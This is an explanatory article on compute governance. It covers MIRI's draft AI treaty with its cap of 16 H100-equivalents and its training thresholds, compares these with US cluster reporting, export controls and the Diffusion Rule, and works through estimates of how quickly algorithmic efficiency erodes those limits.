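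A third server makes the set a covered cluster. The definition does not mention ownership, so on a literal reading, three companies with one server each in a shared commercial data centre would together have a covered cluster. If one company kept the same three servers in three cities, with no fast connection and no common task, they would not be covered. But the treaty also forbids splitting up a cluster to evade the rule, or rotating chips among sites to defeat monitoring. So the three-city arrangement could be legal for a company with three local offices but illegal for one that had separated its servers to avoid inspection.

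Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a single product that joins 72 chips of a newer generation than the H100. Even if each chip were only as fast as an H100, the rack would have four and a half times the computing power the cap allows, so nobody could install one outside a declared facility. *If Anyone Builds It* lists the rack as an example of a covered cluster, along with Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a group of 32 Google TPU v6e chips and every supercomputer.

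### Are gaming cards AI chips?

Only AI chips count towards the total, and the definition of an AI chip is loose. It starts with specialised chips designed primarily for AI, which would seem to exclude a card designed for video games. It then lists GPUs without distinguishing between kinds, and allows for hardware designed for other purposes that can be effectively repurposed. The draft leaves a more precise definition to an annex that has not been written.

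Whether gaming cards count as AI chips makes no difference to someone with one gaming PC, because its capacity is far below the threshold. It could matter to a large gaming venue or a university computer room. If the cards count, 94 RTX 4090s in one building are a covered cluster, even if nobody has ever used them for AI.

The question came up in an online discussion of the book. The book's supplementary material compared the H100 with ordinary consumer processors and described AI chips as tens to thousands of times better at AI work. A reader objected that the H100 should be compared with powerful consumer GPUs, since the rule would affect their owners first, and doubted that the H100 was thousands of times better than those.

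One of the passage's drafters largely agreed about the numbers. The gap between an H100 and the best consumer GPUs was probably less than tenfold, the drafter replied, and some desktop GPUs that Nvidia markets for AI were within a factor of three of the H100. The drafter expected a treaty to control those desktop GPUs as AI chips, but defended the comparison with ordinary computers as a way to judge the treaty's burden on society. Banning the top consumer GPUs would not be so bad, the drafter argued, while banning laptops would be very disruptive or impossible. The drafter had only weak opinions on where to draw the boundary and would leave it to the treaty's technical staff.

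Other participants pointed out that gaming cards have less memory, which makes it harder to train large models on them. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, while an RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32. Because TPP does not include memory, the definition overstates how useful gaming cards are compared with H100s of the same total speed.

MIRI's *Summary* of the 2025 report puts the H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, a more modest comparison than the supplement's. It also describes the limits as a way to prevent the training of superintelligence while leaving out most household and personal use. MIRI therefore probably doesn't want inspectors to visit gamers, but a treaty would have to settle the matter in its definition.

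### Declaring and moving chips

Governments would be responsible for registration and would have to impose matching rules on owners in their own countries. Each government would have 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find the covered clusters in its territory, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available and how they are connected. Governments would have to update it at least every 90 days.

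They would also have to give 14 days' notice before AI chips changed hands or moved, even within one country. Under the treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the transfer could go ahead once the international agency had had a chance to observe it, but Scher and colleagues would require the technical body's approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction, so that nobody could report chips as scrapped and keep using them.

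### The limits on training

The same agreement also limits training runs by their number of operations.

| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Above 10²² FLOP | Report before starting, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, if it is post-training | Prohibited |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

The general ban begins at 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the training compute at which European law presumes systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold. Scher and colleagues chose this number because it was slightly below the training compute of models near the state of the art in August 2025. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. They expect models below the threshold to be harmless with present algorithms, and they want some margin in case algorithms improve.

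The lower limit for post-training mainly targets existing models. By the middle of 2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10²⁴ operations to train, and developers had published the parameters of many of them. No treaty could stop people from running the published models, but one could stop them from using large amounts of computation to make those models more capable. The draft therefore counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training.

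Before a run above 10²² operations, the developer's government would have to submit all the training code and an estimate of the total computation, and give officials supervised access to the data. Under the If Anyone Builds It treaty, the run would be approved if the agency did not respond within 30 days, although the agency could extend that period as often as it liked. In the version led by the US and China, inspectors from both countries would have to approve the run on site, according to MIRI. During training, officials could ask for copies of the model and halt the run if the model's abilities or behaviour worried them.

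The council in the website's treaty could, by a two-thirds vote, permit activities such as safety evaluations or developing self-driving cars and medical technology, including training runs above 10²⁴. The treaty would treat unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. It would require permission before such training, whereas EU law lets a provider rebut the presumption.

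In other respects, the treaty's count is less thorough than the EU's. It defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters, so the computation used to generate synthetic data seems not to count, though the EU includes it in most cases. The limits also apply to each run separately, and the treaty has no explicit rule for adding up several post-training runs on the same model, while both the EU and California count cumulatively.

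The training limits apply to everyone, including people whose chips are below the cap. Someone could own 16 H100s without permission but would need permission for a training run above 10²² operations.

### Why sixteen?

Scher and colleagues base the limit of 16 on who owns clusters of that size and how much training one allows, not on a measurement of how many chips are dangerous. They describe all their numbers as best guesses that need more study.

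Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and individuals rarely own that much hardware. MIRI compares the limit to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Most hobbyists would therefore avoid inspection, and many academic groups could keep their machines where they are, but the cap would cover practically every commercial AI data centre. A lower limit would cover many more owners, whose chips governments would find harder to locate.

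The cap also helps enforce the limits on training. A run on 16 chips would take about a week to reach the reporting threshold of 10²² operations and about two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. Hobbyists are therefore unlikely to cross the reporting threshold by accident. An owner could still secretly exceed it in the second week, so the cap is much better at preventing banned runs than unreported ones.

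Scher and colleagues argue that old chips will still matter even if new ones soon make up most of the world's computing power, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips and not on their share of the total. A cluster that could train a dangerous model today will still be able to do so when it is a tiny fraction of what exists. The agreement would therefore require governments to find the chips already sold as well as track those leaving the factory.

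The figure of 16 also depends on algorithms not getting much better. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, the largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored shrinks at the same rate. Sixteen H100-equivalents would become about five after one year and less than one after three. The agreement would therefore restrict research into more efficient training, training spread across many sites, and methods suited to consumer hardware. Scher and colleagues expect that, without such restrictions, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

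## Has any law already tracked or limited who holds AI chips?

The United States has adopted one measure to track AI chip holdings and one to limit them. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make the owners of very large computing clusters report them, and in January 2025 the department limited how much computing power most foreign countries could buy. President Trump's administration had abandoned both measures by the middle of May 2025. Neither capped the number of chips an American company could own in the United States.

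A law can require owners to report their AI chips, require permission to sell or move them, or limit the total anyone may hold. MIRI's draft agreement would do all three. American law has mainly required permission for transfers, through export controls.

### Reporting what one possesses

Executive Order 14110, best known for its training threshold of 10²⁶ operations, had a separate clause on hardware. Companies, individuals and other organisations that "acquire, develop, or possess a potential large-scale computing cluster" were to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power (Federal Register, 2023). This duty applied whether or not anyone had trained a model on the cluster.

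The order gave an interim definition of such a cluster, which the Commerce Department was to replace and then keep up to date. The machines had to be in a single data centre, with network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, and have a theoretical maximum speed of 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI. About 101,000 H100s reach that speed on 16-bit numbers. The order did not specify a number format, and an H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so about 50,000 would have been enough if 8-bit operations counted. Even the lower number is more than 3,000 times MIRI's limit of 16.

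The definition covered only machines in the same data centre, so a company with 40,000 H100s at each of three sites would not have had to report them, no matter how fast the connections between the sites were. MIRI's definition would count those chips together if the company used them for a common task.

The order also told the department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to report foreign customers who trained a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Until the department wrote its own definition, this meant a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and was trained on a cluster above the 10²⁰ line. This interim definition combined a training threshold with a hardware threshold, so it would not have covered the same model trained more slowly on a cluster below that line.

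In January 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs US export controls, first sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models, the broadly capable models that the order targeted. In September 2024 it proposed a rule (Federal Register, 2024) that would have required companies and individuals to report every quarter on training runs above 10²⁶ operations and on large clusters they were acquiring or building, including anything planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent them questions, with 30 days to answer.

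The proposal's definition of a cluster dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data centre and raised the network speed threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. Like MIRI's definition, it excluded the extra computing speed that chips gain by skipping zeros. An owner with several sites might have had to report under this version, depending on how the sites were connected.

Most of the detailed questions would have been about models. The list of mandatory topics largely matched what the order required of model developers. It did not mention the location or capacity of clusters, although the order required both. The list was not exhaustive, so the bureau could have added questions about them.

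The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them large technology companies, and that new respondents would together spend about 5,000 hours a year on the reports. It would have kept the information confidential. It justified the rule on national defence grounds, saying the government had to know whether American companies could supply the armed forces with capable and reliable models, and which companies had the hardware to develop them. The proposal would not have stopped owners from adding more chips.

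Comments on the proposal closed in October 2024, and the bureau had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The revocation removed the bureau's instruction to collect the reports, but its power to demand them came from the Defense Production Act and an older executive order. A future president could therefore probably revive cluster reporting without a new law, if Congress keeps the Act in force. According to the Congressional Research Service, a later executive order repeats some of the tasks in Biden's order but expands oversight of advanced models on a voluntary basis.

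### Controlling transfers

American export controls apply when a chip leaves the United States, moves from one foreign country to another or changes hands within a foreign country. The rules use Total Processing Performance (TPP), a measure of speed, to decide which chips need a licence. MIRI adopted the same measure to define a covered cluster.

The main category of controlled chips includes any with a TPP of at least 4,800. An H100, at 15,840, has more than three times that. The category also includes chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. Without this second test, a manufacturer could divide a powerful design into several small chips that each stayed below 4,800, and the buyer could connect them. Export restrictions on a further category of somewhat weaker chips apply to fewer countries.

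These thresholds apply to each chip separately, whereas MIRI would add up the TPP of all the chips in a cluster. Exporting even one H100 to China requires a licence, but under MIRI's scheme a cluster of up to 16 H100s could stay unmonitored.

The export rules also distinguish powerful chips designed or marketed for data centres from those that were not, a distinction MIRI's draft leaves open. Exporters of the second group may be able to use a lighter procedure than a full licence, and in some cases they only have to notify the bureau in advance. A gaming card can therefore be treated differently from a data-centre chip of similar speed. MIRI could settle the status of gaming cards in the same way, though a buyer might still assemble many of them into a cluster.

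Export controls do not reveal who holds chips inside the United States. An American company needs no export licence to buy 100,000 H100s for a data centre in Texas. For chips sent abroad, licences record which shipments the government approved, but not necessarily where the chips are several years later. The bureau has cited public reports that Chinese companies used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips they could not import directly.

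The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require controlled chips to be equipped before export with a way to verify their location. Exporters would also have to tell the government if they learned that chips had been diverted. The bill would help officials find chips abroad, but it would not create a register of chips that stay in the United States.

### Which chips can go to China?

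The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security later adopted a presumption of denial for the most capable chips, meaning that it would normally refuse a licence. In January 2026 it relaxed that policy for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100 with more and faster memory. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the bureau reviews applications to export a chip from the United States to China case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP does not account for memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data to and from memory.

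Exporters must also show that:

- American customers will not have to wait longer for their own orders
- production for China will not take factory capacity away from chips for the United States
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half the number shipped to American customers
- the recipient will screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote use
- an independent American laboratory has tested a sample of each shipment.

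The 50% limit comes closest to a cap on total holdings, but it applies to shipments of one product and rises with American sales. If American customers received 600,000 H200s, Chinese customers could receive up to 300,000. Exporters could also seek licences for a different chip with its own allowance. The bureau said it aimed to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, but the rule set no fixed ceiling on China's stock of chips.

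After the change, the presumption of denial still applied to chips for a Chinese company's data centre in, say, Malaysia, even if the bureau might approve the same chips for the company's site in Shanghai. It also applied to chips shipped to China from a third country. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that case-by-case review was available within China even where a separate rule on chips for supercomputers also required a licence. The bureau expected to receive about 100 more applications a year and could refuse any of them.

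### Limiting totals by country

In its last week in office, the Biden administration went beyond controlling individual shipments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world and limited how much computing power many countries could import. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes this as a shift from restricting exports to China and a few other countries to controlling who could import chips, how many, and where they could use them.

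The rule divided the world into three groups. Companies from the United States and 18 allied destinations, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could generally buy chips for use within that group without a licence or a numerical limit. They had to certify that they would not pass the chips on without permission. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo remained under the existing strict controls. Every other country, including India, Switzerland and EU members such as Poland, had a national allocation of chips.

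That allocation was 790 million TPP in total for 2025 through 2027. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) equated this with 50,000 advanced GPUs, and dividing by the TPP of an H100 gives almost the same number. A government that made suitable security commitments to the United States could double its country's allocation.

| Limit in the AI Diffusion Rule | TPP | H100-equivalents |
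|---|---|---|
| One buyer's small orders in a year, without a licence | 26.9 million | about 1,700 |
| One country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | about 50,000 |
| One country with a government agreement | 1.58 billion | about 100,000 |
| One approved company in one country, start of 2025 | 633 million | about 40,000 |
| One approved company in one country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | about 100,000 |
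| One approved company in one country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | about 320,000 |

The exemption for small orders would have let a university or hospital buy far more hardware than MIRI would leave unmonitored. A buyer could use it every year, but only when buying directly from an exporter, not through a distributor. Manufacturers could receive chips to build into products, or store them before sale, without using up the country's allocation. They had to record chips entering and leaving each facility, and could not use the chips to train models.

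Larger buyers could apply to become "validated end users", which required them to let the government review their ownership, security and business connections. A validated company from outside the allied group received its own allocation in each country where it operated (see the last three rows of the table). Its chips did not count towards the country's 50,000, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Several such companies could operate in one country, so India could have had many times 50,000 advanced chips, as long as most of them belonged to validated companies. The national figure was somewhat like MIRI's cap, because it limited the chips outside a supervised system but allowed many more inside it.

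Companies from the allied group could obtain a single approval for data centres almost anywhere in the world. In return, they had to notify the bureau 180 days before chips went to a new data centre. They also had to keep no more than 25% of their total computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7% in any single country there. American companies had to keep at least half of their total in the United States. An American company with chips equivalent to a million H100s would have needed at least 500,000 of them at home and could have put at most 70,000 in India.

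Here American law came close to regulating domestic holdings. Officials needed to know a company's total computing power to check its percentages, including chips in the United States that had never needed an export licence. But only companies that wanted this approval had to comply, and they could add as many chips at home as they liked. Adding them would have increased the number they could place abroad.

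### Counting chips and controlling models

Under the Diffusion Rule, the bureau would have counted only chips exported from January 2025 onwards, even though the rule described the allocations as limits on a country's or company's "installed base", which suggests all the chips there. A country that already had 30,000 H100s could therefore apparently have imported its full allocation of 50,000 more. Chips would have stopped counting once they were broken, lost, resold or moved elsewhere, even though a reported loss might conceal a diversion. Scher and colleagues would require certified destruction before a chip stopped counting.

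The bureau forecast how the clusters needed to train the largest models would grow, and set the allocations for validated companies about 12 months behind that growth. Companies outside the allied group could then build large data centres, but not the largest of their time. A company's allocation in each country would have grown eightfold between the start of 2025 and 2027. The bureau planned to set later figures in annual reviews with other departments. MIRI's figure of 16 does not depend on the size of the leading clusters.

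The rule also required a licence to export the weights, or parameters, of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. A closed model is one whose developer has not published the weights. Published weights needed no licence, and the bureau placed no new limits on foreigners who used an American model over the internet. The bureau wanted to control weights as well as chips because a thief can copy weights and immediately send them anywhere.

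The Diffusion Rule also used the training threshold in its conditions for buying chips. Companies in the allied group had to certify that they would not, without permission, rent outsiders enough computing power to train a closed model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Without that condition, a foreign developer who could not import a large cluster could have rented one in an allied country. The rule measured its chip limits in TPP and used a total number of operations to decide which models, and which uses of rented chips, needed further control.

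### What happened to the Diffusion Rule

Most of the rule's requirements were due to start on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, arguing that the requirements would have stifled American innovation (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The limits on national totals were never tested, so nobody learned whether officials could count a country's chips accurately or whether buyers would evade the allocations.

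Parts of the rule's text stayed in the regulations after the announcement. The bureau relaxed its policy on China in January 2026 by amending a paragraph from the Diffusion Rule. In March, the government's regulatory agenda still listed an intention to rescind parts of the rule, as quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

By then the administration had considered a global system of its own. In February 2026 the Commerce Department sent a draft rule to other agencies for review, as part of its effort to replace the Biden framework, according to BusinessToday's *US Withdraws Proposed Rule on Global AI Chip Exports* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that the draft would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world. The department withdrew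 it on 13 March without giving a reason, and an official described the discussions as preliminary.

### How a fixed hardware figure ages

The Diffusion Rule ended too soon to show what happens to a numerical limit as chips improve. The 1990s export limits on supercomputers, set in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), lasted longer. Under rules from January 1996, an exporter needed a licence to send a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a military user, or above 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian user, in countries such as China, Russia and India.

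Congress soon added requirements that also used the lower figure, 2,000 MTOPS. From 1998, exporters had to notify the government before sending any computer above that level to these countries, and officials had to check on the machines after delivery. The law thus controlled transfers and provided some later monitoring of what buyers held.

Ordinary business computers quickly became fast enough to exceed these limits. Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush repeatedly raised the licensing threshold, which by early 2002 was 190,000 MTOPS, 95 times the military limit of 1996. Buyers could also connect several computers, each below the threshold, into a more powerful system than the rules allowed them to import as a single machine. The government replaced MTOPS with a new measure in 2006.

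MIRI's cap would handle connected machines better because it applies to their combined capacity. A gaming PC with one RTX 4090 has only a small fraction of the capacity the cap allows, but improving consumer hardware would eventually reach any fixed limit. In the 1990s, officials could respond to such improvements by raising the limit, since they mainly wanted to keep the most powerful machines of the day from military rivals. By MIRI's reasoning, the safe limit falls as algorithms improve, so regulators might have to lower the cap just as ordinary computers were approaching it.

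## How much training could a capped stock of chips do?

MIRI's estimate that 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10²⁴ training operations comes from dividing the size of the training run by the speed at which the chips work:

time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation)

Scher and colleagues assume that the owner trains with 8-bit numbers, on which an H100 performs about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and that utilisation is 50%, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen chips then perform 16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶, operations per second. At that speed, a training run of 10²² operations takes about 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. Training time is proportional to the number of operations and inversely proportional to the number of chips.

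The table applies the formula to the main training thresholds, assuming 50% utilisation. The last column is for a cluster just large enough to require reporting under the 2023 executive order.

| Size of the training run | 8 H100s | 16 H100s | Cluster at 10²⁰ operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² (MIRI: monitoring begins) | 15 days | 7.3 days | 3 minutes |
| 10²³ (MIRI: ban on post-training) | 146 days | 73 days | 33 minutes |
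| 10²⁴ (MIRI: general ban) | 4 years | 2 years | 5.6 hours |
| 10²⁵ (EU: presumption of systemic risk) | 40 years | 20 years | 2.3 days |
| 10²⁶ (California and the 2023 order) | 400 years | 200 years | 23 days |

The order's thresholds for cluster size and training compute matched fairly well. A cluster just large enough to require reporting could have passed the training threshold in a little over three weeks, while one a tenth of the size would have needed almost eight months.

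MIRI's cap protects much better against training a model from scratch than against further training of a published one. MIRI calls a two-year run to 10²⁴ operations "unprecedentedly long" and thinks somebody might detect it. But the draft also bans post-training above 10²³ operations, and the owner of 16 H100s could download a published model and reach that limit in about ten weeks.

The assumed utilisation makes less difference. The two-year run would take almost three years at 35% utilisation and one year at 100%, which no real cluster achieves.

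By the same formula, a cluster at the speed limit in *A Narrow Path*, 10¹⁹ operations per second, would need about six years at 50% utilisation to reach the 10²⁷ operations at which that proposal bans training.

One reader of MIRI's proposal used this kind of calculation to argue that the cap was too low. The reader pointed out that the largest training runs had used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations without causing a catastrophe. Even if methods became ten times as efficient, about 64 H100s would need 50 years to match such a run, so the reader suggested allowing that many. This assumed 16-bit numbers, and with 8-bit numbers the same reasoning would allow only about 32 chips. Most of the remaining gap between the two caps exists because MIRI wants to prevent smaller runs, starting from 10²⁴ operations, a five-hundredth of the reader's figure.

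### Why the number format matters

The two-year figure is for training with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. With 16-bit numbers, 16 H100s would take four years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

The choice of number length barely affects a chip's TPP, because TPP multiplies speed by the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,980 trillion on 8-bit ones, so its TPP is 15,840 either way (990 × 16 or 1,980 × 8). The two products aren't equal on every chip. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) finds that each halving of the number length gives two to four times as many operations per joule on recent hardware. Energy efficiency is not the same as speed, but if a chip's speed more than doubles when the number length halves, its TPP goes up.

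A cap in TPP therefore only loosely limits the raw number of operations. Some newer chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which the H100 was not designed to do. A cluster of these chips with the same TPP as 16 H100s could perform 4-bit operations twice as fast as the H100s perform 8-bit ones, and would reach 10²⁴ operations in about one year. The resulting model might not be as good as one trained with 8-bit numbers, because 4-bit numbers are less precise.

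Number formats also matter for rules that count operations. California's law makes no adjustment for bit length. MIRI's draft takes the higher of the raw count and its 16-bit equivalent, but does not explain how to convert. If the conversion scales with bit length, as TPP does, 10²⁴ 8-bit operations still count as 10²⁴, because their 16-bit equivalent would be half that. The same number of 32-bit operations would count as 2 × 10²⁴.

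The two rules should therefore give the same total for floating-point training with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and MIRI's rule is stricter only for longer formats.

### Counting capacity instead of chips

A limit on the number of chips would become looser whenever a manufacturer released a faster chip. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts Nvidia's 2026 chip, the R200, at about 1.8 × 10¹³ training operations per joule on 4-bit numbers, and its power draw at 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts. Multiplying these figures gives 3.2 to 4.1 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, at least as many as 16 H100s can perform on 8-bit numbers.

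Measured in TPP, which corrects for the shorter numbers, one R200 equals between four and ten H100s. TPP excludes speed gained by skipping zeros, so the exact figure depends on how much of the R200's quoted speed comes from that. If the law allowed 16 chips of any kind, an owner could hold 16 R200s, with the capacity of roughly 65 to 170 H100s. A cap of 16 H100-equivalents would allow only a few R200s.

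Capacity also gets cheaper, though. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that each year a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing capacity as the year before. At that rate, 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would cost about $135,000 five years later. Many more people could then afford a cluster close to the cap.

### How fast is training becoming more efficient?

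So far the calculation shows only how many operations an owner can perform. How capable a model those operations can train depends on algorithmic efficiency, which improves as developers find better training methods and data.

MIRI's report assumes that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls threefold each year. This is an older figure, from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study found that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, with an interval of about 1.8 to 6.3. If the fall is threefold, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About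 AI Development*.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still relies on the 2024 study for its range of two- to sixfold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses threefold in its own calculations but also mentions a newer estimate of sixfold. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

The sixfold estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that capability depends on training compute in this way:

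capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, because models in a generation share methods and data. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

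The answer depends heavily on k. Two of the Llama generations implied a four- or fivefold fall, but Llama 3.1 implied a twentyfold fall, and the researchers could not explain the difference. Their full range runs from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement a year.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives still higher figures for models from 2023 to 2025. Its author used an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of several scores, he fitted a line through the models that had set a new record for the least compute used to reach that score. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines. He forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

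The lines in the longer version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* range from a twofold fall each year to a 30,000-fold one. A critic in the discussion below the post took this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable, and added that developers are more likely to have tuned recent models to do well on benchmarks. But the critic agreed that threefold was too low for the kind of progress the post measures.

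Catch-up progress measures how quickly a small training run becomes able to match what a larger run achieved first. It is the most relevant kind of progress for a cap on chips, because the owner of a small cluster doesn't have to be first and can copy published methods or train on text written by a larger model.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews most of these studies. Its author's best guess is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold each year, including improvements in post-training, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. He calls the evidence shoddy. Developers rarely publish their compute figures, and few benchmarks stay useful long enough to show a trend. Nearly all the estimates come from models that companies happened to build, not from experiments.

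Some of the estimates also assume that all developers are equally efficient at any given time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need to reach the same capability. Improvements shared by all developers came to only 7.5-fold over the whole period the paper covers. An industry average may therefore greatly understate what the most efficient developer could do with 16 chips.

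At least one recent estimate is still close to threefold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, cites a 3.2-fold yearly improvement, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. The underlying study measured how fast the price of running open models fell for a fixed score on a test of scientific knowledge, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. This is indirect evidence about training, since it concerns the cost of using a model, and the paper notes that the study covers few models over a short period. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, reports published estimates ranging from 3 to 60. Threefold is still possible, but most of the newer central estimates are higher, so it is a poor choice of cautious assumption for someone designing a cap.

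### Do small training runs benefit as much?

Better methods may help large training runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared small models trained with old and new methods. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about an eighth of the compute of the LSTM, which it replaced, to reach a modest level of accuracy, and one twenty-ninth to reach a better level.

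Most of the other changes they tested helped about equally at every size, and none helped very much. The 2024 study had estimated that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold improvement at small scales.

This is only slightly reassuring for a cap of 16 H100s. Epoch AI points out that the largest experiments in the paper used about 10¹⁸ operations, and the paper extrapolates from them to larger scales. A capped cluster can perform a million times as many operations within two years, so its owner would gain from many of the methods that work best at scale. The effect would matter more for a single home computer, which could become dangerous later than a constant yearly rate suggests.

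A ban on large runs might also slow the improvement, if much of the measured progress came from using ever more compute. Epoch AI considers this plausible but thinks better training data also explains much of the progress. Developers could keep improving their data without large runs.

### How both limits lose their force

As training becomes more efficient, a training threshold and a cap on chips have to fall at the same rate to keep giving the same protection. The next table shows how fast both would have to fall at different rates of improvement. The last column gives the time until one Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming card with about a sixth of an H100's capacity, could train a model as capable as one that 16 H100s can train today.

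| Yearly fall in compute needed | Cap equal to 16 H100s, after one year | After two years | Ban equal to 10²⁴, after two years | One RTX 4090 matches 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 × 10²³ | after 4.1 years |
| Sixfold | 2.7 | 0.4 | 2.8 × 10²² | after 2.5 years |
| Tenfold | 1.6 | 0.2 | 10²² | after 2 years |
| Twentyfold | 0.8 | 0.04 | 2.5 × 10²¹ | after 1.5 years |

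At the sixfold rate, regulators would have to lower the cap below one chip within two years. Barnett thinks governments could probably no longer control AI through computing power once a single consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model. The last column doesn't predict when that will happen, because MIRI expects models trained on 16 H100s with present methods to be harmless, and gaming cards have less memory than H100s.

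Gains in training efficiency weaken a fixed training threshold just as much. After two years of threefold annual improvement, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ today, which is close to the European threshold. A developer could then train a model about as capable as one the EU now presumes to pose systemic risk, using about a tenth of the compute that triggers the presumption. At the tenfold rate, runs that MIRI's draft leaves entirely unrestricted would after two years produce models as capable as those from runs it now bans.

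Some of this erosion would happen before any agreement began. MIRI chose its thresholds in 2025 and imagined the agreement taking effect one or two years later. It already suspected the threefold figure was too low.

Regulators would also have to lower the two limits together. Suppose that after a year of threefold improvement they lowered the threshold for banned training to 3.3 × 10²³ operations but left the cap at 16 H100s. An unmonitored cluster could then reach the threshold in eight months instead of two years. Lowering the cap to about five chips as well would bring the time back to two years.

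A timetable of yearly cuts would work only if progress were steady. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years' progress at the threefold yearly rate. Gundlach and colleagues put the transformer's advantage over the LSTM at about 77-fold for the largest models of 2017. Another invention like it could make a cap much too high before regulators noticed. This is one reason MIRI wants to restrict research into better methods as well as lower the limits.

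## What do training-compute thresholds catch and miss?

Training-compute thresholds catch the largest training runs, which only a few companies can afford. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it thinks took at least 10²⁵ operations to train, the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. They come from a dozen developers, including OpenAI, Google, Huawei and the oil company Saudi Aramco. Only two of the models, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, appear to exceed California's threshold of 10²⁶. The newest entries on Epoch's list date from mid-2025, so both totals are probably higher now.

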